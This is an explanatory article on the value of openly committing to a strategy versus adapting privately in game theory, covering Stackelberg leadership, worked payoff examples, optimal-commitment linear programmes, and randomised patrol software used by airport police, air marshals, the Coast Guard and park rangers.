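# Committing openly or adapting in private: strategy for agents whose policies others may inspect

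## What is the choice between committing openly and adapting in private?

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants, called agents or players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Each follows a policy, or strategy, which is a complete rule for what it does in each situation, including any use of chance. An agent can usually influence how much the others know about its policy. It can commit openly by fixing its policy irrevocably and letting the others see it and respond as they like. Or it can adapt in private by keeping its policy hidden and revising it as it learns how the others behave.

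In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the classic case against the intuition that private adaptation is safer because it keeps every option open and reveals nothing. His German book, later published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), examined duopoly, a market with two sellers, which Augustin Cournot had analysed a century earlier. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) credits him with perhaps the first model of commitment.

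For example, suppose that two firms have no costs and that the market price equals 120 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one firm can fix its output first and the other can see it, the first firm's best choice is 60. The second firm's most profitable reply is 30, so the price falls to 30, and the first firm earns 1,800 while the second earns 900. The first firm would then prefer to cut its output to 45, which would earn it 2,025 if its rival stayed at 30. But a rival that expected this cut would have produced more than 30, so the first firm benefits from being unable to change its output.

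### The U/D game

A smaller example shows the same effect and a second one that is not visible in the duopoly. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) analyzes a game in which one player picks a row, U or D, and the other picks a column, L or R. Each cell of the payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. U gives the row player a higher payoff than D whatever the column player does, 1 instead of 0 against L and 3 instead of 2 against R. The column player can work this out, so it plays L, its best response to U, which is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff against U. Each player gets a payoff of 1. U and L form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies each of which is a best response to the others.

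The row player can also look for its maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff against any opponent. Here that is U again, which always gives it at least 1. The column player's maximin strategy is less obvious, because L gives it 0 if the row player chooses D, and R gives it 0 if the row player chooses U. Tossing a fair coin to choose between L and R guarantees it an average payoff of 0.5. This is a mixed strategy, meaning one that picks actions at random with set probabilities.

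Now suppose the row player commits to D before the column player moves, and the column player sees this. The column player's best response to D is R, and the row player gets 2, twice its equilibrium payoff. Game theorists call the row player here the leader and the column player the follower. Merely announcing D would not change the outcome. As Conitzer points out, the row player would still gain 1 by switching to U, whichever column the other side chose. The column player would expect the switch and choose L.

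The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, the column player expects 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R, so it chooses R. The leader then gets 3 with probability 0.49 and 2 with probability 0.51, for an average of 2.49. Moving the odds closer to even brings the average closer to 2.5.

| What the row player does | Column player's reply | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff |
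|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at the same time as the column player | L | 1 | 1 |
| Announces D without any commitment | L | 1 | 1 |
| Commits to D | R | 2 | 1 |
| Commits to U with probability 0.49 | R | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| Commits to U with probability 0.5 | R, on a tie | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When the row player plays U exactly half the time, L and R are worth the same to the column player, and the figure of 2.5 assumes that the column player breaks the tie in the row player's favour. Under that convention, 2.5 is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to a mixed strategy that the follower sees. If the column player broke the tie the other way, or if the row player played U slightly more than half the time, the row player would earn about 0.5.

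Part of this gain comes from the column player, whose payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, its maximin guarantee. No other fixed odds on U and D could push it lower, because a column player who knows the odds can always pick a column that gives it at least 0.5 on average. If the row player commits to always playing D instead, the column player's payoff stays at 1.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, analyses what is in effect the same game, with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, and also finds that commitment is worth 1.5 more than equilibrium play. A plain commitment to D secures 1 of that 1.5 and randomising adds the other 0.5, so he overstates the result when he concludes that a leader who cannot randomise captures none of the gain. For a much broader class of games, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved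 that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as those it could get without leading.

### Public odds and private draws

The leader in the U/D game announces that it will play U or D with equal probability, but the follower has to choose before it learns which was drawn. If the follower could see the result first, it would answer U with L and D with R. The leader would then get 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get by committing to D outright. This is why Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from choosing at random which action to commit to. In the second case the follower sees the outcome of the draw, so randomising can never help the leader.

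The same point holds in rock-paper-scissors, a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who openly commits to Rock will lose every round to an attentive opponent, but one who openly commits to choosing each move at random a third of the time loses nothing by it, because all the opponent's moves do equally well against those odds. In two-player games of pure conflict, the best open commitment is always a maximin strategy, and it earns the same as equilibrium play.

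Whether a computer program's random draw stays secret depends on how the program is built. If it generates a fresh random number at the moment it acts, someone who reads the code learns only the odds of each move. But most software computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a reader who also obtains the seed can work out the moves of a mixed strategy in advance.

### Seen or unseen, fixed or adaptive

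According to Conitzer, a leader's commitment must be absolute, and the follower must see it before moving. Open commitment and private adaptation differ on both points, but the two can vary separately. A policy may be visible or hidden, and it may stay the same or respond to what the agent learns about the other side. Sellers provide an everyday example of each combination.

| | Others see the policy | Others do not see the policy |
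|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A shop with printed prices and no haggling | A reserve price that a seller sets before an auction and tells nobody |
| Adaptive | A shop that promises in its window to match any competitor's price | A market trader who sizes up each customer before naming a price |

In the U/D game, committing to D helps the row player only if the column player can see the commitment. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe "is not a leader". If the row player commits to D in secret, the column player has no reason to expect anything but U and chooses L. The row player has then given up its flexibility and earns 0, whereas committing openly would have earned it 2.

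Private adaptation gets the row player 1 against a column player who reasons as above, but it can do better than commitment against one who does not. Suppose the column player picks R out of habit in every one of many rounds. A row player who notices this can play U and get 3 a round, whereas committing to even odds would bring 2.5. If the habit is L, adapting brings 1 and the commitment only 0.5. The commitment helps only through the response it draws, so it has no purpose against an opponent who does not respond to it. Conitzer allows for the same exception in rock-paper-scissors, where committing to equal odds loses nothing unless the opponent, say, always plays Scissors, since a player who noticed that could win every round with Rock.

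A policy can also be both visible and adaptive, as the price-matching promise is, and how well it does depends on its rule. Suppose the row player moves second, after seeing the column player's choice. If its known rule is to do whatever is best for itself, it will always play U, so the column player will choose L and the row player will get 1. Suppose instead that a rule binds it to answer L with D, and to answer R with U 99 times in 100 and with D otherwise. The column player now expects 0 from L and 0.01 from R, so it chooses R, and the row player earns 2.99 on average, more than any fixed mixture could bring. The rule works only because it is binding, since after L the row player would rather play U and get 1. Programs that read each other's source code before acting can go further, because each can make its behaviour depend on the other's whole policy instead of on a single move.

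Whether a strategy is fixed or adaptive depends partly on how it is described. The market trader who sizes up customers follows some rule, even if the trader could not state it, and that rule may never change. Unlike the shop with printed prices, the trader acts on what they learn about each customer. Once others know an agent's rule, they can predict how the agent will adjust, even if its actions vary widely.

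### What an observer may see

An observer who "sees a policy" may see any of several things, and they differ in what they allow the observer to do.

The simplest thing an observer can see is the action itself, as when von Stackelberg's second firm sees how much the first has produced. When the follower sees the action before responding, the leader gains nothing by randomising. An observer with a copy of a computer agent may also be able to see its action in advance by running the copy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) calls this pure-strategy simulation when the run reveals the action the agent will take. If the agent draws fresh random numbers each time, the run shows only what it might do.

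An observer may instead know the probabilities, as the even-odds commitment requires, though in practice observers often learn them only indirectly. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019), the follower sees only a finite number of the leader's past actions and best-responds to the probabilities that would make those actions most likely. Such estimates can easily lead to the wrong response when the follower is nearly indifferent. If a row player plays U with probability 0.49, about 35% of samples of ten actions will contain six or more U's, and a column player who took such a sample at face value would choose L.

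An agent's code reveals more than a list of odds, because it also shows what the agent would do in situations that have not yet come up. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, write programs that read and respond to an opponent's program. Access may also be partial. In the model of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), each program can have incomplete information about the other, represented as beliefs about its code.

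Finally, an observer may know how an agent learns without knowing what it will do next. Someone who knows that a trader drops the price by a tenth after every refusal can refuse a few times before buying, accepting a short-term loss to get a lower price later. Garrido-Merchán describes the mathematical version of this, called opponent shaping. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as though the other side would stay the same, while a shaping agent also accounts for how its own move will change what the other side learns. Knowing an agent's learning rule is enough to exploit it, even if its policy adapts and its current state is hidden.

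Software agents make commitment unusually easy. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who published a method for computing optimal commitments in 2006, remarked that deploying finished agent code is a commitment, because the program then acts as its code directs and the designer has no further choice to make in the game. Garrido-Merchán describes frozen weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment. Freezing the weights meets only one of the two requirements for commitment, since the other side must also be able to see what the network will do. A network with frozen weights can still respond to what the other side tells it, so its actions may adapt even though its rule is fixed. The commitment also lasts only until the designer releases an update.

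## How much is a commitment worth when others can see it?

In a two-player game, a leader who openly commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, and von Stengel and Zamir proved the same for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a pair of actions at random, using probabilities both players know, and tells each player only its own action. Neither player can gain by ignoring this advice. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player can't infer anything from its advice about what the other will do.

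### Why the leader cannot do worse

Take any Nash equilibrium in which the leader plays x, the follower plays y and the leader's payoff is v. Now suppose the leader commits to x openly.

1. Because y is a best response to x, every action that the follower sometimes plays under y is itself a best response to x. Otherwise the follower could gain by dropping the worse ones.
2. The payoff v is a weighted average of what x earns the leader against each of those actions. At least one of them must therefore earn the leader v or more.
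3. The follower is indifferent between these actions. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader earns v or more from x, and its best commitment can only be better than x.

The proof for correlated equilibria is similar. A follower advised to play a column can work out how likely each row is given that advice, and the advised column is a best response to those probabilities. The leader's overall payoff is an average over the advice the mediator might give, so the leader's payoff under at least one piece of advice is at or above that average. The leader can publish the row probabilities that go with that advice and do without the mediator.

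The game of Chicken shows this in numbers. Two drivers approach each other, and each can yield or press on.

| | Yield | Press on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Press on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability one third, and advises each driver accordingly. Both drivers do best to follow the advice, and each earns 5 on average. When the column driver is told to yield, the row driver is equally likely to yield or press on, and earns 6.5 on average. The row driver can earn the same 6.5 without the mediator by committing to even odds of yielding or pressing on, because the column driver then expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pressing on, and so yields. Committing to press on is better still, since the column driver yields and the row driver earns 7.

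Neither proof uses the leader's incentives. In an equilibrium, both players must be content with what they are doing, which rules out many outcomes the leader would like. Once the leader commits, only the follower has to be content.

### Ties and single actions

The proof assumes that an indifferent follower chooses the action the leader prefers. This assumption is usually harmless, because the leader can shift its probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers that action, as in the U/D game.

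The exception is a follower that earns the same from L and R whatever the leader does, because no change in the odds can steer it. If the leader gets 1 when such a follower picks L and 0 when it picks R, every payoff from 0 to 1 is possible both after a commitment and in a Nash equilibrium. The leader loses nothing by committing, but it cannot count on matching its best equilibrium. This is why von Stengel and Zamir compare sets of payoffs. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, explain that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval whose lower end the leader can guarantee. The interval is a single number in non-degenerate games, where no mixed strategy gives the other player more best replies than there are actions in the mix.

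A leader who can commit only to a single action may do worse than in equilibrium. The proof has the leader commit to its equilibrium strategy, which this leader cannot do if that strategy is mixed. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, a leader who openly commits to Rock loses to Paper. If the leader's equilibrium strategy is a single action, the proof still holds, and committing to that action does no harm.

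Leonardos and Melolidakis also show that when the best commitment in a non-degenerate game is a single action, that action and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader would prefer some other action against the follower's reply. Since the follower strictly prefers its reply, the leader could move a little probability to that other action without changing what the follower does, and so earn more, which means the original commitment was not the best one. A leader can therefore earn more than every equilibrium offers only if its best commitment involves randomising. In Chicken the best commitment is to press on, which is already part of an equilibrium, so committing only ensures that the drivers end up in the equilibrium the leader prefers. In the U/D game, committing to D is better for the leader than the equilibrium, but the leader can gain more by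 moving probability to U, up to one half.

They also prove that if both players mix over all their actions in an equilibrium of a non-degenerate game, the leader can always do better by committing, unless its equilibrium strategy is also its maximin strategy. Chicken has an equilibrium of this kind, in which each driver yields two times in three and earns about 4.67. If the row driver publishes exactly those odds, the column driver is indifferent between yielding and pressing on. If the row driver publishes a slightly higher chance of pressing on, the column driver yields, and the row driver earns about 6.33.

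### Why the gain vanishes in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game (a game of pure conflict), the follower's best response to any commitment is the one that leaves the leader with the least. A leader who commits to x therefore earns the minimum that x can earn against any column. Its best commitment is the strategy that maximizes this minimum, which is by definition its maximin strategy.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it, as long as both can use mixed strategies. In a Nash equilibrium the leader earns exactly this payoff. If it earned less, it would switch to its maximin strategy, and if it earned more, the follower would switch to the strategy that holds it down. The best commitment also earns this payoff, so the leader gains nothing over equilibrium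 play by committing. Ties do not matter, because a follower who is indifferent between two actions leaves the leader indifferent too.

*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) proves the same equality for zero-sum games played move by move. According to Leonardos and Melolidakis, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used commitment to define the value of a zero-sum game. They considered one version in which the second player sees the first player's mixed strategy and another with the roles reversed, and found that both versions have the same value.

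This agreement no longer holds once the players' interests overlap. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the one who named the lower gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2, and 2 dollars is also the most either can guarantee. But if one traveller openly commits to 100, the other's best reply is 99, and the first earns 97. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that the best mixed commitment gives both travellers the same payoff, close to the best the pair could achieve, and that it resembles what people do in experiments.

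### One linear programme per reply

Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 method does a separate calculation for each of the follower's actions. Each calculation finds the odds that earn the leader the most while keeping that action a best response. The best commitment is the one with the highest payoff to the leader across these calculations.

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, write this out as a set of linear programmes. A linear programme is the problem of maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums, and computers solve even large ones quickly. Let p(i) be the probability of the leader's action i, let a(i, j) be the leader's payoff when the follower replies with j, and let b(i, j) be the follower's payoff. The programme for reply j is:

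- maximise the sum over i of p(i) · a(i, j),
- subject to: the sum of p(i) · b(i, k) is no larger than the sum of p(i) · b(i, j), for every other reply k,
- where the probabilities p(i) are not negative and add up to 1.

The U/D game needs two programmes. Write p for the probability of U.

| | Making L the best response | Making R the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | p | 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p |
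| Follower's condition | 1 − p ≤ p, so p is at least 0.5 | p ≤ 1 − p, so p is at most 0.5 |
| Best choice of p | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leader's payoff at that choice | 1 | 2.5 |

The leader does best when the follower plays the second column, so its best commitment is to play U with probability one half. This is the point where the follower is about to switch columns, and until then the leader gains from every increase in the probability of U.

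A game with 50 replies needs 50 programmes. Conitzer and Korzhyk merged them into one, which was usually faster in their tests on games with 50 actions a side, though slower on random zero-sum games. The merged programme also gives a short proof of von Stengel and Zamir's theorem. It is the standard programme for finding a correlated equilibrium, without the constraints that ensure the leader cannot gain by switching actions. Removing those constraints cannot lower the maximum.

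Finding the best commitment is also easier than finding the best equilibrium. It is NP-hard to find the Nash equilibrium that gives a particular player the highest payoff, so no known method stays fast on every large game.

### How large the gain can be

The theorem shows that the gain is never negative, but not how large it usually is. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) introduced three ratios to measure it. The value of pure commitment is the leader's payoff from the best single action it can commit to, divided by its payoff without commitment. The value of mixed commitment is the same ratio for the best mixed strategy. The mixed versus pure ratio is the payoff from the best mixed commitment divided by the payoff from the best pure one. For the U/D game, the ratios are 2, 2.5 and 1.25, respectively.

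Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, finds the largest value that each of the three ratios can take in several classes of games. Within each class, that value is the same for all three.

| Class of game | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| Two players with two actions each | No limit |
| Symmetric games with three actions each | No limit |
| Games of successive moves, all visible | No limit |
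| Simple security games with two targets | No limit |
| Routing games with n drivers, delay proportional to traffic | n |
| Routing games with n drivers, delay proportional to the square of traffic | n² |

In a variant of the U/D game, the row player gets 0.01 from U against L, 1 from U against R, nothing from D against L, and 0.99 from D against R, while the column player still wants to match U with L and D with R. U is better for the row player in both columns, so without commitment the players end up at U and L, and the row player gets 0.01. If it commits to D, it gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero. If D against R gives only 0.02 instead of 0.99, committing to D gets the row player just 0.02. Committing to play U and D with equal probability then gets it 0.51, about 25 times as much as committing to the best single action.

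These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all of the leader's payoffs doesn't change how anyone should play, but it lowers the value of mixed commitment in the U/D game from 2.5 to 1.75 and the ratio of 99 to slightly less than 2. The ratio has no limit because the equilibrium payoff can be close to zero. The difference in payoffs is the safer measure. In the variant above, the leader gains 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly the maximum possible.

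The routing results are easier to interpret because delay has a natural zero. Each driver picks a route through a network, and each road gets slower as more drivers use it. The ratios compare delays, so a ratio of 2 means that commitment halves the leader's delay. With n drivers and delay proportional to traffic, the ratio cannot exceed n. A driver alone on the network would take the fastest route, and the other n − 1 drivers can at worst multiply the delay on that route by n.

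Letchford's two-driver example comes close to this limit. The leader must use a main road that costs each driver 1 for every driver on it. The follower can reach the same road through a side street, for a total cost of 4.02, or take a detour that costs 4.03. If the leader makes no commitment, the follower takes the main road and the leader's cost is 2.02. Now suppose the leader commits to going through the side street as well, which adds only 0.02 to its own cost. The extra traffic raises the follower's cost on that route to 4.04, so the follower takes the detour, and the leader's cost falls to 1.04. Without a commitment, the follower could ignore this threat, because the leader would always do better by skipping the side street.

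Extreme cases give little idea of what to expect from an ordinary game, and Letchford and colleagues also averaged their measures over randomly drawn ones. For the smallest games, it is possible to work out an average by hand. Suppose each side has two actions and every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In half of these games the follower has one action that is best whatever the leader does, so no commitment can influence it. The other half divides as follows:

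- In a quarter of them, no equilibrium in single actions exists, and the leader always gains by committing.
- In another quarter, there are two such equilibria, and the leader can secure the one it prefers but no more than that.
- In the remaining half, the leader has a dominant action, as in the U/D game, and commitment helps it about 30% of the time.

Commitment beats the leader's best equilibrium in about one random game in five. It raises the leader's average payoff only from about 0.66 to about 0.70, but the gain is concentrated in a minority of games, where it is quite large. Random payoffs are a poor guide to any particular situation, because real conflicts and markets have structure that random numbers lack.

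*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) reports an experiment on larger random games, with 1,000 games of each size. The leader's actions are divided into groups, and the follower can tell the groups apart but not the actions within a group, so the leader can commit only to how often it uses each group. The leader cannot commit at all when there is only one group, in which case it gets its best correlated equilibrium, and it can commit fully when every action has its own group. Most of the gain came from going from one group to two, so in these games even a crude commitment gave the leader most of the benefit of full commitment.

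### Where the result fails: several followers

Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. A small example shows why. A leader, an ally and a rival each choose left or right. The leader and the ally each earn 1 if they choose the same side and the rival chooses the other. Otherwise they earn nothing and the rival earns 1.

Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin, sends the leader and the ally to the same side, and tells the rival nothing useful. The rival guesses wrong half the time, so the leader earns 0.5 on average. Nobody can do better by ignoring the advice, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

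Suppose instead that the leader publicly commits to choosing left with probability p. The ally does not know which side the leader will draw, and its best strategy is to choose left with probability 1 − p. The pair then succeeds with probability p(1 − p), whatever the rival does. This probability is highest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. The best public commitment therefore earns the leader half of what it gets in the correlated equilibrium.

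With one follower, the leader could publish the odds the follower would have inferred from the mediator's advice. That doesn't work here because the ally must know the leader's side while the rival must not, and both would learn the same thing from a public announcement.

With several followers, the comparison with Nash equilibria also becomes weaker. If the leader commits to its equilibrium strategy, the followers' equilibrium strategies are still best responses to it and to each other, but the followers may settle on a different equilibrium among themselves. For example, two followers who care only about matching each other can both choose the action the leader dislikes. A small change in the probabilities of the leader's strategy will not move them, since neither wants to switch alone.

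Conitzer and Korzhyk's remedy is to let the leader commit to a correlated strategy. The leader announces a probability for each combination of everyone's actions, draws one combination, privately recommends to each follower its action in that combination, and carries out its own. In the example above, the leader restores the 0.5 by promising to toss a coin, tell the ally the result and go to the side the coin picks.

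Their example needs both the commitment and the private advice. The manager of a wildlife refuge chooses between two open places, A and B. A lion chooses between A, B and a hiding place, and a photographer chooses between A, B and staying at home. The manager earns 2 for being where the lion is and 1 if the lion is at the other open place. The lion earns 1 if it meets nobody. The photographer earns 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out and not finding it.

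If the manager announces that it will randomize between A and B, the lion risks meeting it at either place, so the lion hides and the manager earns nothing. If the manager announces that it will always be at A, the lion can go to B. But if the lion goes there more than half the time, the photographer will go there too, so the manager earns at most 0.5 on average. The best correlated commitment is for the manager to toss a coin between A and B, advise the lion to go to the other place and advise the photographer to stay at home. The lion then always comes out and the manager earns 1. A mediator could not achieve this without the commitment, because a manager who knew where the lion was would go there.

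The leader's best correlated commitment is at least as good for it as any correlated equilibrium, however many followers there are. The proof is the same as for two players, and removes the leader's own constraints from the linear programme. Conitzer and Korzhyk also show that this commitment can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game. When a coalition commits jointly, the same approach works if the constraints of all its members are removed.

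Private advice matters much more often in some kinds of games than in others. Conitzer and Korzhyk generated 50 games from each of several families, with ten actions per player. When payoffs were purely random, the advice at the computed optimum carried no information about the other players' actions in 16% of three-player games and 2% of four-player games. In a family where payoffs depend on the lowest effort any player makes, the advice never carried any information.

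Private signals can matter even with a single follower if the game has several stages. In a stochastic game, play moves between several smaller games. Letchford gives an example of one such game where correlation offers an unlimited advantage over commitment, and another where the opposite is true.

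## What did security agencies gain by planning for attackers who watch them?

Police, coast guards and park rangers cannot guard everything at once, and anyone planning an attack can watch their patrols for weeks before choosing a target. This forces the agency into the position of a leader, because a patient observer will learn roughly how often each place is guarded. The agency can still choose those odds, and since 2007 several agencies have used software to do so.

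### The security game

A security game has a defender, an attacker and a list of targets. The defender has fewer resources, such as patrols, checkpoints or guards, than targets. It commits to a mixed strategy, which sets the probability of each way of placing its resources. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the resources are on a given day, and picks one target.

Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if it is guarded when attacked and one for each side if it is not. In an example from *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010), the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10 if the target is guarded, while the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30 if it is not. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who strikes there. The game need not be zero-sum, since both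 sides may prefer an attack on one target to an attack on another.

The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it was guarded. The defender can therefore describe its strategy with one number per target, the probability of guarding it, called its coverage. There are 15,504 ways to assign five patrols to 20 targets, but the defender needs only 20 coverage probabilities.

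Suppose an airport has one guard for a terminal and a car park.

| | Terminal, guarded | Terminal, unguarded | Car park, guarded | Car park, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0 | −9 | 0 | −3 |
| Attacker | −1 | 5 | −1 | 2 |

Let c be the probability that the guard is at the terminal. An attack there is worth 5(1 − c) − c = 5 − 6c to the attacker, and an attack on the car park is worth 2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1. The two are equal when c is 2/3. If c is higher, the attacker goes to the car park, and the defender expects to lose 3c. If c is lower, the attacker goes to the terminal, and the defender expects to lose 9(1 − c). The defender loses less when the attack is at the car park, so it should lower c as close to 2/3 as it can without sending the attacker to the terminal.

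| Chance that the guard is at the terminal | Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car park | −3 |
| 3/4, in proportion to the defender's possible losses | Car park | −2.25 |
| 2/3 | Car park, on a tie | −2 |
| 1/2 | Terminal | −4.5 |

Even odds do badly because the targets differ in value. Weighting the odds by the defender's losses is better, but it still leaves out what the attacker wants. The best coverage puts the guard at the terminal two thirds of the time. A careful defender would stay slightly above that, because just below it the attacker switches targets and the defender's loss jumps from 2 to about 3.

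### Four systems in use

Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) in August 2007. It randomises where and when officers set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which terminals the dog teams patrol. The model allows for several types of attacker, and the researchers worked with security experts to set the payoffs for each type.

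*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, officers ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it in a fixed, repeating sequence, so an observer could predict where it would be next. Jain and colleagues report that checkpoints found 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year, but they caution that the number of checkpoints also varied. According to Taylor and colleagues, a larger security budget had paid for several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would have turned up more drugs regardless of how police placed them.

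IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) assigns armed air marshals to flights for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. The Service was still testing it when Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) presented it in *IRIS*, and limited use began that October. The Service concluded from its own evaluation that IRIS met its requirements but released no details, so the only public figures come from simulations. Jain and colleagues ran simulations using a week of real flight schedules and made-up payoffs. In the largest region, with 2,571 flights, assigning marshals uniformly at random earned 81% of the payoff that the IRIS method earned.

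The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT in the port of Boston since April 2011 to randomise when a patrol boat sets out, which areas it visits and what the crew does there. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, published the only detailed comparison of patrols before and after one of these systems. Before PROTECT, boats patrolled often on one day of the week and rarely on another, and on some days they visited the more valuable areas less often than others. Afterwards the quiet day disappeared and the valuable areas got more visits all week. The crews had changed their patrols in the way the model recommended, but we can't tell from these figures whether any attacker noticed.

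PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) helps park rangers find poachers and their snares. Early versions proposed randomised patrol routes, but PAWS relies more on forecasting than the other systems do. It uses records of past patrols to predict where poachers will go next, as Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) explains. After field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, its developers built it into SMART, software that rangers already used to record their patrols. Poachers strike often and leave snares behind, so PAWS has data that airport police lack.

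Jain and colleagues had criticised schedules based on where past attacks happened, because an intelligent attacker would always be a step ahead of such schedules. The same objection applies to PAWS if poachers watch the rangers, which is a reason to combine its forecasts with game theory. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, who led the project, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Express Tribune that each confiscated snare meant a life saved. However, the number of confiscated snares doesn't show how many snares rangers would have found without PAWS.

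### How strong the evidence is

Nobody has tested any of these systems in a controlled trial against real attackers. Jain and colleagues explain that they did not try at Los Angeles because they would have had to alternate old and new schedules for six months or more while the number of travellers, the economy and the attackers stayed the same. Alternating the schedules would also have changed the behaviour the trial was meant to measure, if attackers respond to what they observe.

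Deterrence is even harder to measure, since it consists of attacks that did not happen. Arrest counts are a poor substitute, because a checkpoint that deterred every smuggler would make no arrests.

In simulations, three dog teams placed by ARMOR's method gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams placed uniformly at random gave −1.47. The simulations scored the schedule with the same model that produced it, so ARMOR's method was almost certain to do better. The comparison still shows how much the defender could gain if the payoffs are right and attackers behave as assumed.

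Laboratory experiments test the second of these assumptions. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which volunteers, playing for money, learned the payoffs and then chose which pirates' treasure to raid. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random guarding in every condition, whether the volunteers saw the pirates' guarding strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. This is the best evidence that the method works against people and not only in theory, though volunteers playing for small sums may not think like terrorists.

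Red-team tests, in which security staff play the attackers, would be more realistic, but Taylor and colleagues note that agencies generally do not run live ones because of the danger to guards. In Boston, the Coast Guard set up a team to assess the port as a terrorist would. The team judged that PROTECT made the patrols a better deterrent, but this was the opinion of experts within the agency using the system.

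Crews also reported more illegal activity after PROTECT arrived, although the number of boats had not increased, and a local business partner remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be "everywhere, all the time." But the same team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so these changes can't all be credited to PROTECT. Tambe co-wrote each of the evaluations by Jain, Taylor, An and their colleagues, and no outside group has published a comparable evaluation of ARMOR, IRIS or PROTECT.

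### When it makes no difference whether the attacker is watching

The agencies did not try to keep their use of game theory secret. ARMOR appeared on television and in national newspapers, and Taylor and colleagues argue that knowing about it gives an attacker no advantage, because the schedule is already designed for an attacker who knows the odds. In *Police behaving predictably*, a trade magazine article, Tambe says that guessing the schedule, even with the software and all its inputs, would be like predicting the roll of 50 different dice. The agencies do keep the randomly drawn schedule secret, as a commitment to a mixed strategy requires.

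But an agency rarely knows whether a particular attacker has watched it. An attacker who hasn't is in effect choosing at the same time as the defender, and the best commitment can then be a mistake, as it is in the U/D game. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in many security games the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the agency can use it whether or not the attacker has watched.

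Their proof has two steps. The first shows that the defender's equilibrium coverage depends only on the attacker's payoffs. In the airport game, a guard saves the defender 9 at the terminal and 3 at the car park, so the defender will split the guard's time only if the attacker chooses the car park three times as often as the terminal. If the game is made zero-sum, so that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, a guard is worth 6 at the terminal and 3 at the car park, and the attacker must choose the car park twice as often. The odds of attack change, but coverage of two thirds still makes the attacker indifferent between the targets. The same rescaling works in any security game. In the zero-sum version, equilibrium coverage keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, so it does the same in the original game.

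The second step shows that the defender's best commitment also minimizes the attacker's best payoff. Suppose it did not. The defender could then start from the coverage that does, and remove a little from each of the attacker's favourite targets so that they become slightly more attractive than the rest. Those targets would still be the attacker's favourites, but each would have more coverage than under the original commitment. The defender would be better off wherever the attack came, so the original commitment could not have been the best.

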